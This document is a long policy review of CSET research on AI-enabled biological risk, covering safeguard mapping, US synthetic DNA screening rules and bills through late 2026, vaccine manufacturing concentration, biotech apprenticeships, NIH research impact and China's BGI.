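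Control of materials is more complicated. Synthesis screening is the best-known example, but experts have proposed checking the buyers of other materials and some equipment too. Scientists also share materials with colleagues, so a check on the first buyer may say nothing about the person who ends up with them. Batalis discusses one central service that verifies customers for many suppliers. It would save each company from repeating the work and could notice a customer whose separate orders look harmless alone but worrying together. (It would also hold a lot of sensitive information about legitimate research.)

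Laboratories for hire use staff or robots to run experiments that customers submit. Batalis found the safety measures at these businesses patchy and often voluntary. She suggests that a person approve each requested experiment and that the laboratory keep records. If an AI system controls the equipment, the safeguards on models and on materials both apply. This overlap is a useful feature of the map because it offers some protection against a new technology before anyone has written rules for it.

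Publication follows the experiment. Journals have different and sometimes vague policies on results that others could misuse, and Batalis proposes a forum where publishers could agree on common policies. Scientists could also weigh the benefits of publishing against how easily someone could misuse the result and how much harm that could do. But if results are withheld, other scientists can't check them and the public may lose trust in research.

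### Surveillance, deterrence and preparedness

Batalis places biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease, at both ends of the map. An outbreak is easier to contain when doctors notice it early, and would-be attackers who expect early detection may decide an attack isn't worth trying.

Deterrence also depends on bioattribution, or working out where an agent came from. Investigators need better methods, reference collections to compare samples with, and more trained people. They may also need samples from other countries, so Batalis recommends international agreements on access and more support for the United Nations mechanism that investigates alleged use of biological weapons. She also recommends a national plan that assigns each agency its role.

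If deterrence fails and somebody makes a biological agent, the main protection left before its release is for intelligence agencies or the police to discover it. Experts have suggested appointing one senior intelligence official to coordinate information on biological threats.

Once a pathogen is spreading, the response is much the same for an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak. Batalis wants tests and treatments that work against many diseases or that scientists can adapt quickly, and a regulatory approval process designed for them. Companies have little reason to develop a medicine for a disease that may never appear, so the government would need to create a market. AI could help to spot outbreaks, design vaccines and manage supplies. According to CSET, Batalis told Axios that better data and AI analysis "might be the difference" between a small outbreak and a much larger one.

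Preparedness is the easiest of these policies to justify, because it is useful even if nobody ever attempts a biological attack and it doesn't require anyone to predict which AI model will be dangerous. But it takes effect when people are already ill, and early detection doesn't help against a toxin that has already reached its victims.

### The four findings

Batalis reports four findings. Some safeguards work on both pathways and others on only one, so a government has to decide which pathway to target. Oversight of research depends mostly on federal funding. Responsibility for biological safety and defence is spread over many agencies, which need to coordinate better. There is no clear, specific definition of the outcomes oversight should prevent.

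The missing definition causes problems at many of these steps. A developer can't test a model for dangerous results, remove dangerous data or decide who needs checking without knowing what counts as dangerous. DNA companies have the same difficulty deciding which sequences are of concern. Batalis explains that a definition is hard to write because a pathogen's danger depends on the circumstances and there is no sharp border between risky and harmless pathogens. But she doesn't propose even a rough draft for others to criticise, which is the report's most disappointing omission.

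Batalis recommends that governments use "imperfect but feasible" safeguards now while working on better ones, rather than wait for a perfect definition. Her example is a rule that covers only named pathogens. Such a rule leaves out some dangerous agents, including all those that don't exist yet, and a clever attacker may get around it, but it still reduces risk compared with having no rule.

Suppose three safeguards each stop half of all attempts. If they work independently, one attempt in eight gets past all three. But if the attackers who get past one are skilled enough to get past the others too, half of all attempts still succeed, the same as with a single safeguard. Layered safeguards therefore help most against people with limited skill and money.

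An imperfect safeguard can also do harm if it slows research on vaccines or treatments. Batalis accepts this and wants governments to ask scientists how a rule would affect their work. In their December 2025 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Batalis and Venkatram again called for stronger safeguards that can adapt as technology changes, according to CSET.

### What the map leaves out

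The map gives no probabilities or costs and doesn't rank the policies, so a minister with money for two measures couldn't use it to decide which two to fund. Rough costs and a ranking would have been feasible, but probabilities may not have been. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted thought that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make AI uplift hard to measure, though they agreed on the value of layered defences.

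Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, attempted such a ranking. They also arranged proposals by the steps towards a biological threat, then judged how feasible each was and how much it would achieve. They gave priority to seven strategies:

- removing dangerous information from models
- filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools
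- using AI agents for biosecurity
- paying people who find safety flaws
- enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment
- improving biosurveillance and attribution
- checking records of how a customer produced a design before making the DNA

Several of these are also in Batalis's report. The clearest disagreement is over removing information, which Dettman and colleagues favour and CSET treats with caution. Dettman and colleagues base their ranking on projected impact, so it doesn't prove CSET wrong, but a government could use it as a starting point.

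The map also doesn't show when a government should act. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). A trigger might be a particular test result that automatically leads to tighter limits on access. Setting such a trigger would require the definition that Batalis found missing.

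Batalis acknowledges the report covers only pathogens and toxins that affect people. It omits diseases of crops and farm animals, damage to the environment, and human genetic engineering. These omissions matter more now than in 2024 because Anthropic has begun to test how its models handle engineered crop diseases. Much of the map would still apply to crops, but the policies for detecting and responding to an outbreak would need to change.

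Batalis also treats attackers as a single group, and suggests that later work look at how states differ from other actors.

### RAND's strategy from 2026

An August 2026 RAND report sorts possible attackers into six types, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). They range from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology capabilities nearly match America's. The report proposes nine measures to control access to information, control access to materials, detect misuse, and deter attackers.

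| | CSET, December 2024 | RAND, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Attacks and accidents of any size that affect people | Attacks about ten times as bad as COVID-19, or worse |
| Attackers | One general type | Six types |
| Main emphasis | Every step, including the response to an outbreak | Preventing a release |
| Time needed | Not estimated | More than four years for the hardest measures |

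RAND sorts attackers by type and concludes that a lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker but will rarely stop a state, which can train its own scientists and make what it needs. CSET's map can't show this difference. States are easier to deter, presumably because they have more to lose if investigators trace an attack to them. Groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. So Batalis's proposals on attribution matter most for states, while checks on customers and models matter most for individuals and small groups.

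RAND's threshold also makes clear which outcomes count, but the range is very narrow. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would fall well below it. The threshold may suit a plan for the worst attacks, but a health department or a university safety office needs a wider scope, closer to CSET's.

RAND and CSET are both open to protecting some biological data. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, wants large projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most easily misused datasets. CSET gives more weight to the downsides of restrictions but accepts that a small set of data may deserve special care. Either approach would require deciding who counts as a legitimate scientist, the difficulty Batalis raised about GPT-Rosalind.

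RAND, like Batalis, treats preparedness as a way to deter attacks as well as respond to them. It also proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs with each other, because a pattern may be visible only when the signs are combined. This goes further than the central customer check in Batalis's report and would be harder to set up, since companies would have to share customer information with competitors or the government.

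Several of RAND's measures are weaker if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but that its abilities are advancing very fast. If the hardest measures take more than four years to build, governments will have to rely on weaker ones until then, which is a good reason to follow Batalis's advice about imperfect safeguards.

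## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Batalis's map does not rank its safeguards, but CSET researchers had already taken a much firmer position on one of them. In June 2024, they called on the US government to require companies, as soon as possible, to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Two and a half years later, no federal law requires this screening, though a new policy for federally funded scientists comes closer to requiring it than anything before.

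### How a seller screens an order

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company that follows good practice screens customers and orders for synthetic DNA. When a laboratory opens an account, the company confirms who the customer is and that the customer plausibly does scientific work. When an order arrives, the company checks the payment and delivery details, and software compares the sequence with databases of sequences of concern. Most software looks for the "best match", the known organism whose genetic code the order most resembles, and flags the order if that organism is a controlled pathogen. Some tools also try to predict what the sequence would do.

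Most flags are not evidence of bad intent. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) points out that researchers often need sequences from dangerous pathogens for legitimate work. Developing vaccines and diagnostic tests are two examples. So a person reviews each flagged order, asks what the customer wants the DNA for, and may contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The seller then ships or refuses the order, and may also tell the police if it looks suspicious enough.

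Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. No seller sees those sequences or can refuse to ship the DNA, so any check has to happen when the laboratory buys the machine or inside the machine itself.

### Who screens, and what it costs them

According to Hopkins, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended in 2006 that policy focus on the point where a customer orders synthetic DNA and a company supplies it. CSET's argument about the step from a digital file to a physical object therefore long predates chatbots.

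Screening has been voluntary for most of the time since. The sellers' main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, was formed in 2009, and its members follow a shared protocol. The members, which include the largest Chinese sellers, represent a majority of the world market. The US health department has published guidance since 2010, but it isn't binding, as *Screening State of Play* (2024) notes. In mid-2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* found that no country legally required sellers to screen.

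Screening by most of the market helps, but someone with bad intentions needs only one careless seller. Hopkins reports that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Consortium membership was also a limited guarantee, because at that time the consortium audited a company's screening only when the company joined.

Cost is the main reason that some companies don't screen orders. Software can do the comparison, but companies must pay people with rare expertise to review flagged orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* cites a figure of £0.95 per order for checking whether customers for gene-length DNA are legitimate. That is a small amount, but competitors who skip the check save it on every order. Screening also makes up a growing share of an order's cost, because the price of synthesising a gene has fallen more than tenfold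 in about two decades.

Rose and colleagues conclude that the voluntary system puts careful companies at a commercial disadvantage. Rose's coauthor James Diggans works for Twist Bioscience, which has endorsed bills to require screening, so the group isn't disinterested. Their conclusion is still believable, because markets tend to undersupply safeguards that cost the seller money and mostly protect people other than the buyer.

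### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was meant to change those incentives. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that the order directed federal agencies to set standards for screening sequences and customers, work out how to manage databases of sequences of concern, and develop a way to stress-test sellers' screening. It also required them to make compliance a condition of federal funding for life-science research.

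The funding condition, which applied to buyers, gave the other measures their force. A president can attach conditions to grants without asking Congress, but imposing a general duty on private companies usually requires a law. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House science office released on 29 April to carry out the order, only encouraged sellers to screen. But scientists spending federal research money would have to buy from sellers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an official guide from the health department. Sellers could still ignore the framework, but they would lose those customers.

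California had tried something similar on a smaller scale, with a 2022 law on gene synthesis providers and its public universities. Tying screening to federal funding is quick, and it reaches foreign companies that want American university customers. But it doesn't cover a buyer who spends private money at a company with no federally funded customers. Batalis found the same gap in the oversight of pathogen research, which also depends on federal funding.

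CSET wrote a commentary on the order's provisions for DNA screening and biological risk, dated 16 November 2023, 17 days after Biden signed the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists the commentary in its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

### Why it is hard to decide what to flag

The order asked for standards, which have to specify which sequences count as concerning. Asimov Press, a magazine about biology, explains that a tool can't just flag everything that resembles a dangerous virus, because the public databases also contain engineered sequences that combine DNA from several organisms. Rose and colleagues add that many entries in these databases have wrong or ambiguous labels. In 2024 sellers and software companies mostly dealt with this by building private databases, so two careful sellers could reach different decisions about the same customer's order.

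A wider list also creates more work for reviewers. Suppose a seller receives 10,000 orders a month. If its software flags 1% of them, reviewers have to check 100 orders. If a wider list flags 5%, they have to check 500, almost all of them from honest customers, whose experiments are delayed. The seller then has to hire more experts or spend less time on each order, and tired reviewers who see too many false alarms are more likely to miss a dangerous order.

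Customers are no easier to judge. Rose and colleagues ask whether a scientist needs relevant publications before ordering a sequence of concern, and whether company registration is enough to vouch for a new diagnostics firm. Neither question had an agreed answer when they wrote. Requiring publications would shut out young scientists and start-ups, while accepting registration alone would let in anyone who registers a company. The suppliers' reviewers also had no agreed definition of a legitimate purpose, and some were weighing the risks and benefits of a customer's research on their own.

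A detailed public list of dangerous sequences would help sellers screen orders consistently, but it could also be misused. Rose and colleagues found less agreement about how much to disclose, and to whom, than about almost any other question they examined.

Any list will also become outdated, so DNA screening is a good example of why Batalis and Venkatram asked for adaptable safeguards in their 2025 Bulletin essay.

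### CSET's 2024 paper

The call for a mandate came from *Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a six-page article in the journal *Applied Biosafety* by Batalis, Schuerger, and Gigi Gronvall and M. E. Walsh of Johns Hopkins University. The team analysed how chatbots and biological design tools affect the security of DNA orders, and based its findings on its members' experience in the field. The paper reports no survey of sellers or trial of screening software, so its findings are expert argument and depend on the quality of its reasoning.

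The reasoning separates chatbots, which generally make it easier to get information that someone could misuse, from design tools, which may give new abilities to a person who already intends harm. Batalis's 2023 explainer makes the same distinction, but it is more useful when applied to DNA orders because the two kinds of AI put different pressures on a seller.

Batalis argued that chatbots mostly help people with pathogens that scientists have already described. If so, chatbots may lead more people to try to order something dangerous, but the orders will be for threats already on screening lists. Screening is well suited to catching such orders, so it would become more valuable. AI design tools make screening less reliable because they can produce new sequences, against which a list of known threats is less useful.

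In their conclusion, Batalis and colleagues call compulsory screening a critical step but predict that design tools will make such a rule less effective over time. They want the government to act early to limit the damage. Later research supports their concern about screening that relies on lists of known sequences.

Advocates of a rule rarely admit that it will get worse, and doing so makes the paper more credible. Its weak point is the vague timing, since "over time" could mean two years or twenty, and a government deciding how much to spend on screening would want to know which.

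The paper makes six recommendations to the US government, although the entry for Batalis and colleagues in a federal health database lists five. The recommendations aim to preserve AI's benefits while reducing its risks. According to CSET's summary, the paper also covers ways AI could strengthen safeguards. Researchers have since begun to evaluate one such use, helping sellers with their most labour-intensive customer checks.

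Batalis and colleagues wanted a mandate on sellers, which went further than the policy at the time. The White House framework, released seven weeks earlier, put the obligation on federally funded buyers.

### Eighteen months without a settled policy

In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order that had created the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, this called the framework's standing into question, but nobody had formally withdrawn it, and parts of it were still due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

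Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It also called for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover buyers who don't receive federal funding, which is closer to what CSET had proposed than anything in Biden's order.

The deadline passed in August 2025 with no new framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that the order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. This was a practical problem for university purchasing offices, because the old rules were formally due to be replaced and nobody could say what the new ones would require.

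The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes effect in stages until October 2027. Organisations that receive federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from suppliers on a public government list. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from a company that trains research staff, a supplier qualifies if it sends every order above a minimum length to a screening service that NIST has verified, confirms who its customers are, reports flagged orders to the authorities, and keeps records for at least eight years.

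The biggest improvement is verification. The 2024 framework relied mainly on sellers to declare that they followed it. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening, including by trying to defeat it. This should reduce the problem of sellers screening against different private lists, and it gives a public body the difficult decisions about what to flag.

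The policy is also stricter about benchtop machines than the earlier framework, which covered their sale. It requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports that violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

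Scientists who had wanted compulsory screening welcomed the policy, with some reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but he finds some of its key terms vague and expects it to create a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers, who are often already overstretched.

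Gronvall, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was less enthusiastic. She told the same reporters that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines, since it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She also worries that the attention to synthetic DNA leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. CSET's gain-of-function study supports this concern, since some of its experiments needed no made-to-order DNA.

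Funding is another weakness of the policy. NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the agency has the budget to do so much work so quickly. If NIST can't test the screening services properly, the system will start to resemble the old one while requiring more paperwork.

### The bills in Congress

The new policy still binds buyers through federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the policy expresses a hope of covering all orders but has no way to do so, and that a later administration could rewrite it. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to take on the cost of screening.

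Congress is considering a bill that could fix this. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. Hopkins describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen orders. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the bill would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and would use audits and adversarial tests to check compliance.

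| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Buyers who spend federal life-science money | Organisations that receive federal life-science funding | All sellers with US customers |
| Proof that a seller screens | Mainly the seller's own declaration | Screening that NIST has tested and verified | Audits and adversarial tests |
| Can a president change it alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
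| Position in late 2026 | No longer current policy | In stages until October 2027 | Not enacted |

The House has a bill of its own, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists it as introduced on 31 August 2026 and before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already planning for the next Congress and wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one that covers every seller, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year and a review of those rules every two years.

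Compulsory screening has wide support, so the obstacle is something else. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening and record-keeping, as did Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter. Senator Jon Ossoff raised the letter with the White House science office three weeks later, and Ossoff (2026) quotes its warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode".

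AI companies have an interest in this argument, because a law on DNA sellers makes a different industry pay for a risk that AI may increase. But the sellers signed as well. They also have an interest, because a mandate would impose the same costs on competitors who now avoid them. Hopkins warns that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and may end up with rules that suit them. Cheap screening services and public standards would reduce this problem.

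### Why a mandate is still worth having

If design tools are going to weaken screening, it is fair to ask why a government should build a whole system around it now.

One answer is that design tools weaken screening unevenly. Inexperienced people who rely on chatbots will most likely order known sequences, which screening against lists catches well. Fewer people have the skill to design new sequences with these tools. A screening mandate would therefore keep much of its value against the larger, less skilled group, which is also the group that better chatbots are most likely to enlarge.

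Sellers also verify every customer's identity, whatever the customer orders, and better design tools don't change that. But they normally do a deeper review of a customer's purpose only after the sequence check flags an order, so if the lists miss more dangerous sequences, fewer customers will face that review. That is a good reason to put more effort into checking customers when they open an account, while continuing to screen orders.

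Even if screening fails to stop an attack, eight years of order records would give investigators somewhere to start. Batalis wanted this kind of evidence for tracing an agent to its source. Screening can also catch careless work. A flagged order may be how a university's biosafety officer first hears about a project, and the officer can then ask whether the laboratory is suitable for it.

American screening rules could also reduce risk abroad, because foreign sellers would have to comply to keep their American customers. Hopkins estimates that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for access to its market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The European Union is considering its own mandate, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's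 bill has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms, so there will be gaps in screening for years.

Screening is one of several layered safeguards. It is not sufficient on its own, and CSET never claimed that it was. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. But screening costs less than most of the proposals on Batalis's map, and most large companies already do it.

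How long screening stays useful will depend on how Congress writes the law. A statute with a fixed list of pathogens would start to go out of date as soon as it passed. A statute that requires every seller to screen and has NIST update the lists and tests could keep up with the design tools for much longer, if Congress also funds NIST's work.

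## The bioeconomy: factories, workers, research money and China

Screening can stop a dangerous order, but people who are already ill need tests, treatments and vaccines, which have to be developed and produced in large quantities. This is why CSET, a security centre, writes about factory sites, apprenticeships and research grants. Its April 2023 report on viral families had already argued that the United States needs a pipeline of medical products against pandemics, from basic research to approved treatments.

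The bioeconomy is also a source of jobs and wealth. In *A Shot of Resilience*, Batalis and Puglisi (2023) cite an estimate that it brought in nearly $1 trillion in 2016, about 5% of American GDP. The aim of creating jobs can conflict with the aim of securing the vaccine supply. A new American factory creates jobs but may not make the supply any safer. Americans are also protected by a cheap, reliable vaccine from Belgium, even though it creates no American jobs.

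### Where America's vaccines come from

Batalis and Puglisi tried to identify the factory that makes each vaccine on the American market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 78 licensed vaccines in November 2022. They dropped five discontinued ones and searched the FDA's public documents on the other 73. They looked only for the site that produces the finished vaccine, in its vial or syringe, not the sites that make its active ingredients, so a vaccine counted as American in their data may still depend on a foreign ingredient.

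The search was harder than it should have been because the FDA had blacked out many of the factory details and some documents contradicted each other. The FDA's most recent leaflet for one typhoid vaccine was from 2013 and had been out of date since another company bought the product.

About 23 of the 73 vaccines had at least one American factory, and 29 were made only abroad. The documents did not show whether the other 21 had an American factory. The foreign factories were in Canada, Israel and Europe, and none was in China. Batalis and Puglisi conclude that the United States relies on foreign manufacturers for the majority of its vaccines. That is true of the 52 vaccines whose factory locations are known, but Batalis and Puglisi have not established it for all 73. If the other 21 were all made in the United States, 60% of the vaccines would have an American factory.

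The other main finding is that vaccine production is concentrated in a few factories. The FDA documents showed 46 vaccines with a single approved factory and only three with more than one. Four factories made 29 of the vaccines. The FDA also keeps a list of the medicines a country most needs in an emergency, and 22 of the 33 vaccines on it came from a single site.

A company can't quickly move production if that site closes. Manufacturers grow vaccines in living cells, and details such as air flow can affect the quality of the product. The FDA therefore has to approve each new site, even when the same company owns it and already makes other vaccines there. Building a factory and training its staff takes two to five years, or longer. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck had to borrow $240 million worth of its own cancer-preventing vaccine, Gardasil 9, from the national stockpile.

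Batalis and Puglisi's data don't support their further claim that the lack of backup factories is already causing shortages. Of the seven vaccines that had run short since 2016, three came from a single site, and there was too little information to tell whether the other four did. Since 63% of all the vaccines came from a single site, three out of seven doesn't show that single-site vaccines run short more often than others.

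They propose protecting the current supply first, because new factories take years. The government would treat vaccine factories as critical infrastructure and add routine vaccines, such as the measles vaccine, to the national stockpile. It would also rate manufacturers on the quality of their systems, to give careful companies an advantage. Companies could print factory locations on their labels to make weak points visible. If that revealed too much to attackers or competitors, the FDA could publish totals by country instead. In the longer term, the government would pay for training and cheaper production methods, buy from new manufacturers, and help foreign customers pay for American vaccines.

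The stockpile is the most convincing of these proposals because it works whatever causes a shortage and wherever the factory is. The case for moving production to the United States is weaker. Batalis and Puglisi point out that the pandemic disrupted shipping in 2020, which is a real risk with imports, but a single American factory can still flood or suffer a cyberattack. Two factories in two friendly countries might be safer. It is also awkward to treat imports from allies as a weakness while asking other countries to rely on American exports. Without an estimate of what backup factories would cost, they are hard to compare with a larger stockpile.

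Batalis has since argued that supply is only one part of preparedness. According to CSET, her op-ed in Defense One described the faltering American response to a measles outbreak as a sign of serious weaknesses in public health and biodefence.

### Training people to run the factories

New factories also need technicians. *Biotech Manufacturing Apprenticeships* (Koslosky, Batalis and Kinoshita, 2025) examines an attempt to train them in North Carolina. Registered apprentices earn a wage while training on the job, take classes, and finish with a nationally recognised credential. Most American apprentices work in construction and other skilled trades, but the model may also suit drug manufacturing, because technicians do similar work at different companies and often don't need a four-year degree.

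The North Carolina Life Sciences Apprenticeship Consortium shared a $25 million federal grant with other projects in 2022. Each company registers and runs its own apprenticeship, while the consortium provides an administrator, standard documents and joint recruiting. Participants start with BioWork, an existing certificate course in basics such as following written procedures and working in a clean room. By September 2024, the consortium had 14 member companies and had given 214 people this initial training.

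The evidence comes from seven interviews. Six were with people who had helped set up the programme or worked on the state's wider training efforts. The seventh was with a former apprentice from a different programme, because the consortium had not yet begun recruiting its own apprentices. So the study shows how people built the programme but not whether it works, and Koslosky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine long-term results. CSET's *Biotech Manufacturing Apprenticeships Policy Takeaways* is less careful and calls apprenticeships "one proven way" to fill the gap.

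Koslosky and colleagues turned the interviews into a guide for other regions and industries, with eight tasks in three phases:

- **Exploration:** measure the shortage of workers, check that an apprenticeship suits the job, and find partners.
- **Design:** choose who will run the programme, ask employers what they need, and decide whether to require a preliminary course.
- **Implementation:** organise the work inside each company, and recruit.

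A company can run an apprenticeship alone, hire an outside organisation to manage it, or join a consortium. Running it alone gives the company the most control but takes the most effort. Consortium members share the costs but make decisions slowly.

Much of this is common sense, and the accounts of what went wrong are more useful. Companies in North Carolina were growing so fast that their recruiters had little time for a new scheme. The managers senior enough to commit money often didn't know the daily work well enough to plan the training, so companies had to send different people at different stages. The former apprentice left her programme early because she could earn more doing the same job as a regular employee. Her managers were happy to have gained a trained worker, but an official who counted only completed apprenticeships would have recorded a failure.

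Koslosky and colleagues also warn against depending on one source of money. Two months later, the North Carolina Community College System's *State’s Apprenticeship Program Achieves Record Growth, Faces Uncertain Funding Future* (2025) reported that expiring federal grants threatened the growth of apprenticeships across the state. Life-science companies have announced $24.5 billion of investment in North Carolina since 2021, which could create more than 15,000 jobs, according to NCBiotech's *NC’s $230M biomanufacturing training investment*. Compared with that number of jobs, 214 trainees is a small start, although BioWork graduates can also take a job directly, without an apprenticeship.

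Other states may find the model hard to copy. North Carolina already had the certificate course, the colleges to teach it, and an organisation that employers had trusted for years.

### What NIH research leads to

The National Institutes of Health is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In August 2025, CSET tried to measure how far the research it funds spreads into new products, using patents as a sign that someone saw commercial value in an idea.

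CSET first combined 130 million patent records into 70 million patent families, each covering one invention that its owner may have registered in several countries. Software then grouped the families into 116,370 patent clusters by comparing their titles, abstracts, official classification codes and citations of one another, much as CSET sorts papers into research clusters. ETO cautions that a human expert would sometimes group the patents differently.

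For CSET's *The NIH’s Impact on Research and Innovation*, Quinn, Batalis and Rebecca Gelles used the NIH's public grant records to identify the papers and patents it had directly supported. They found more than 3 million papers since 1980, about 1% of the papers in CSET's collection, and 84,000 US patents. NIH-funded papers appeared in about half of all research clusters and in 92% of those in medicine. The table gives the results for patents.

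| Share of patent clusters that | All fields | Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain an NIH-funded patent | 4% | 51% | 59% |
| Cite a research cluster containing NIH-funded papers | 39% | 97% | 93% |

Their example is the group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic. Four of these products had combined sales of more than $41 billion in 2024, and none has an NIH-funded patent. But the drugs' active ingredients belong to a patent cluster that draws on 2,405 research clusters, and 96% of those contain NIH-funded papers. Quinn and her colleagues conclude that the NIH contributed to the basic research behind the drugs.

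#### What the links can prove

These numbers show that NIH-funded work is present almost everywhere in medicine, but they are much weaker evidence of what that work caused. Three million papers are enough to put more than 30 in every research cluster on CSET's map, so it isn't surprising that they appear in half of the clusters. The 96% for Ozempic is also less striking next to the 92% for medicine as a whole. Almost any drug, successful or failed, would produce a similar figure.

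The link in the second row of the table is especially loose, because a patent cluster can qualify by citing a research cluster that contains NIH-funded papers, even if somebody else paid for the cited paper. Li, Azoulay and Sampat used a stricter method, following individual grants over 27 years. About 10% of grants led directly to a patent, and 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Even a direct citation doesn't prove that the invention depended on the grant, since another funder might have paid for the same research.

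To show that funding has an effect, researchers need to compare similar fields whose funding differed for reasons unrelated to their promise. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others, somewhat by chance. The areas with extra funding went on to produce more patents by private companies. This is much better evidence than CSET's that the money matters, though CSET's maps show more fully where NIH-funded work ends up.

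CSET's count of direct patents may also be too low. GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, found that inventors don't consistently disclose NIH support in their patents. Of the 19,055 patents in one GAO table, 2,525 had the wrong award number.

#### The argument over cuts

The snapshot was the background to an op-ed that Batalis, Quinn and Gelles wrote for Barron's in May 2026 about proposed cuts to the NIH. According to CSET's *Government-Funded Research Seeds Entire Industries. What Would Be Lost Without It* (2026), they argued that NIH-funded research is fundamental to new medicines, the growth of biotechnology and American competitiveness. Azoulay and his colleagues' results support the general point. But neither study is enough to predict how much harm a particular cut would do, because that depends on which projects lose their money and whether anyone else pays for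 them.

Batalis argued in The National Interest that funding cuts would also weaken the oversight and resources that protect scientists and the public from accidents, according to CSET. Most American oversight of risky research depends on federal funding, so a laboratory that switches to private money may no longer be subject to it. A laboratory that closes after losing its grant is no longer a risk, so the effect on safety depends on whether the work stops or continues under weaker supervision.

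### BGI and the Chinese state

Much of the interest in the American bioeconomy comes from fear of losing it to China. CSET's most detailed study of this is *China, Biotechnology, and BGI* (May 2024), by Puglisi and Chryssa Rask. BGI is a Chinese group of companies that reads DNA for hospitals and researchers, and its affiliate MGI makes the machines for this. Puglisi and Rask worry that scientists around the world will come to depend on Chinese companies for this work, which would give those companies access to genetic data and early research ideas.

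Puglisi and Rask wanted to know how far the Chinese state supports and influences BGI. They started from five company filings covering 2019 to 2022, added press releases, Chinese web searches and financial databases, and identified 445 related organisations. The filings cover only the two listed companies, so they contain much less about the private parts of the group. Puglisi and Rask did not verify the companies' statements. CSET has posted a table of the related organisations, so outsiders can check at least some of the work.

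Puglisi and Rask report several kinds of state support for BGI and MGI. Chinese government investment funds hold stakes in both companies. Financing from a state bank allowed BGI to buy 128 DNA-reading machines in 2010. BGI also runs China's national gene bank, and some executives have held government posts. In 2021 China told public buyers to prefer a list of domestic products that includes MGI's machines. Puglisi and Rask accept that any one of these could happen at a company anywhere, but they consider the combination abnormal for a private business.

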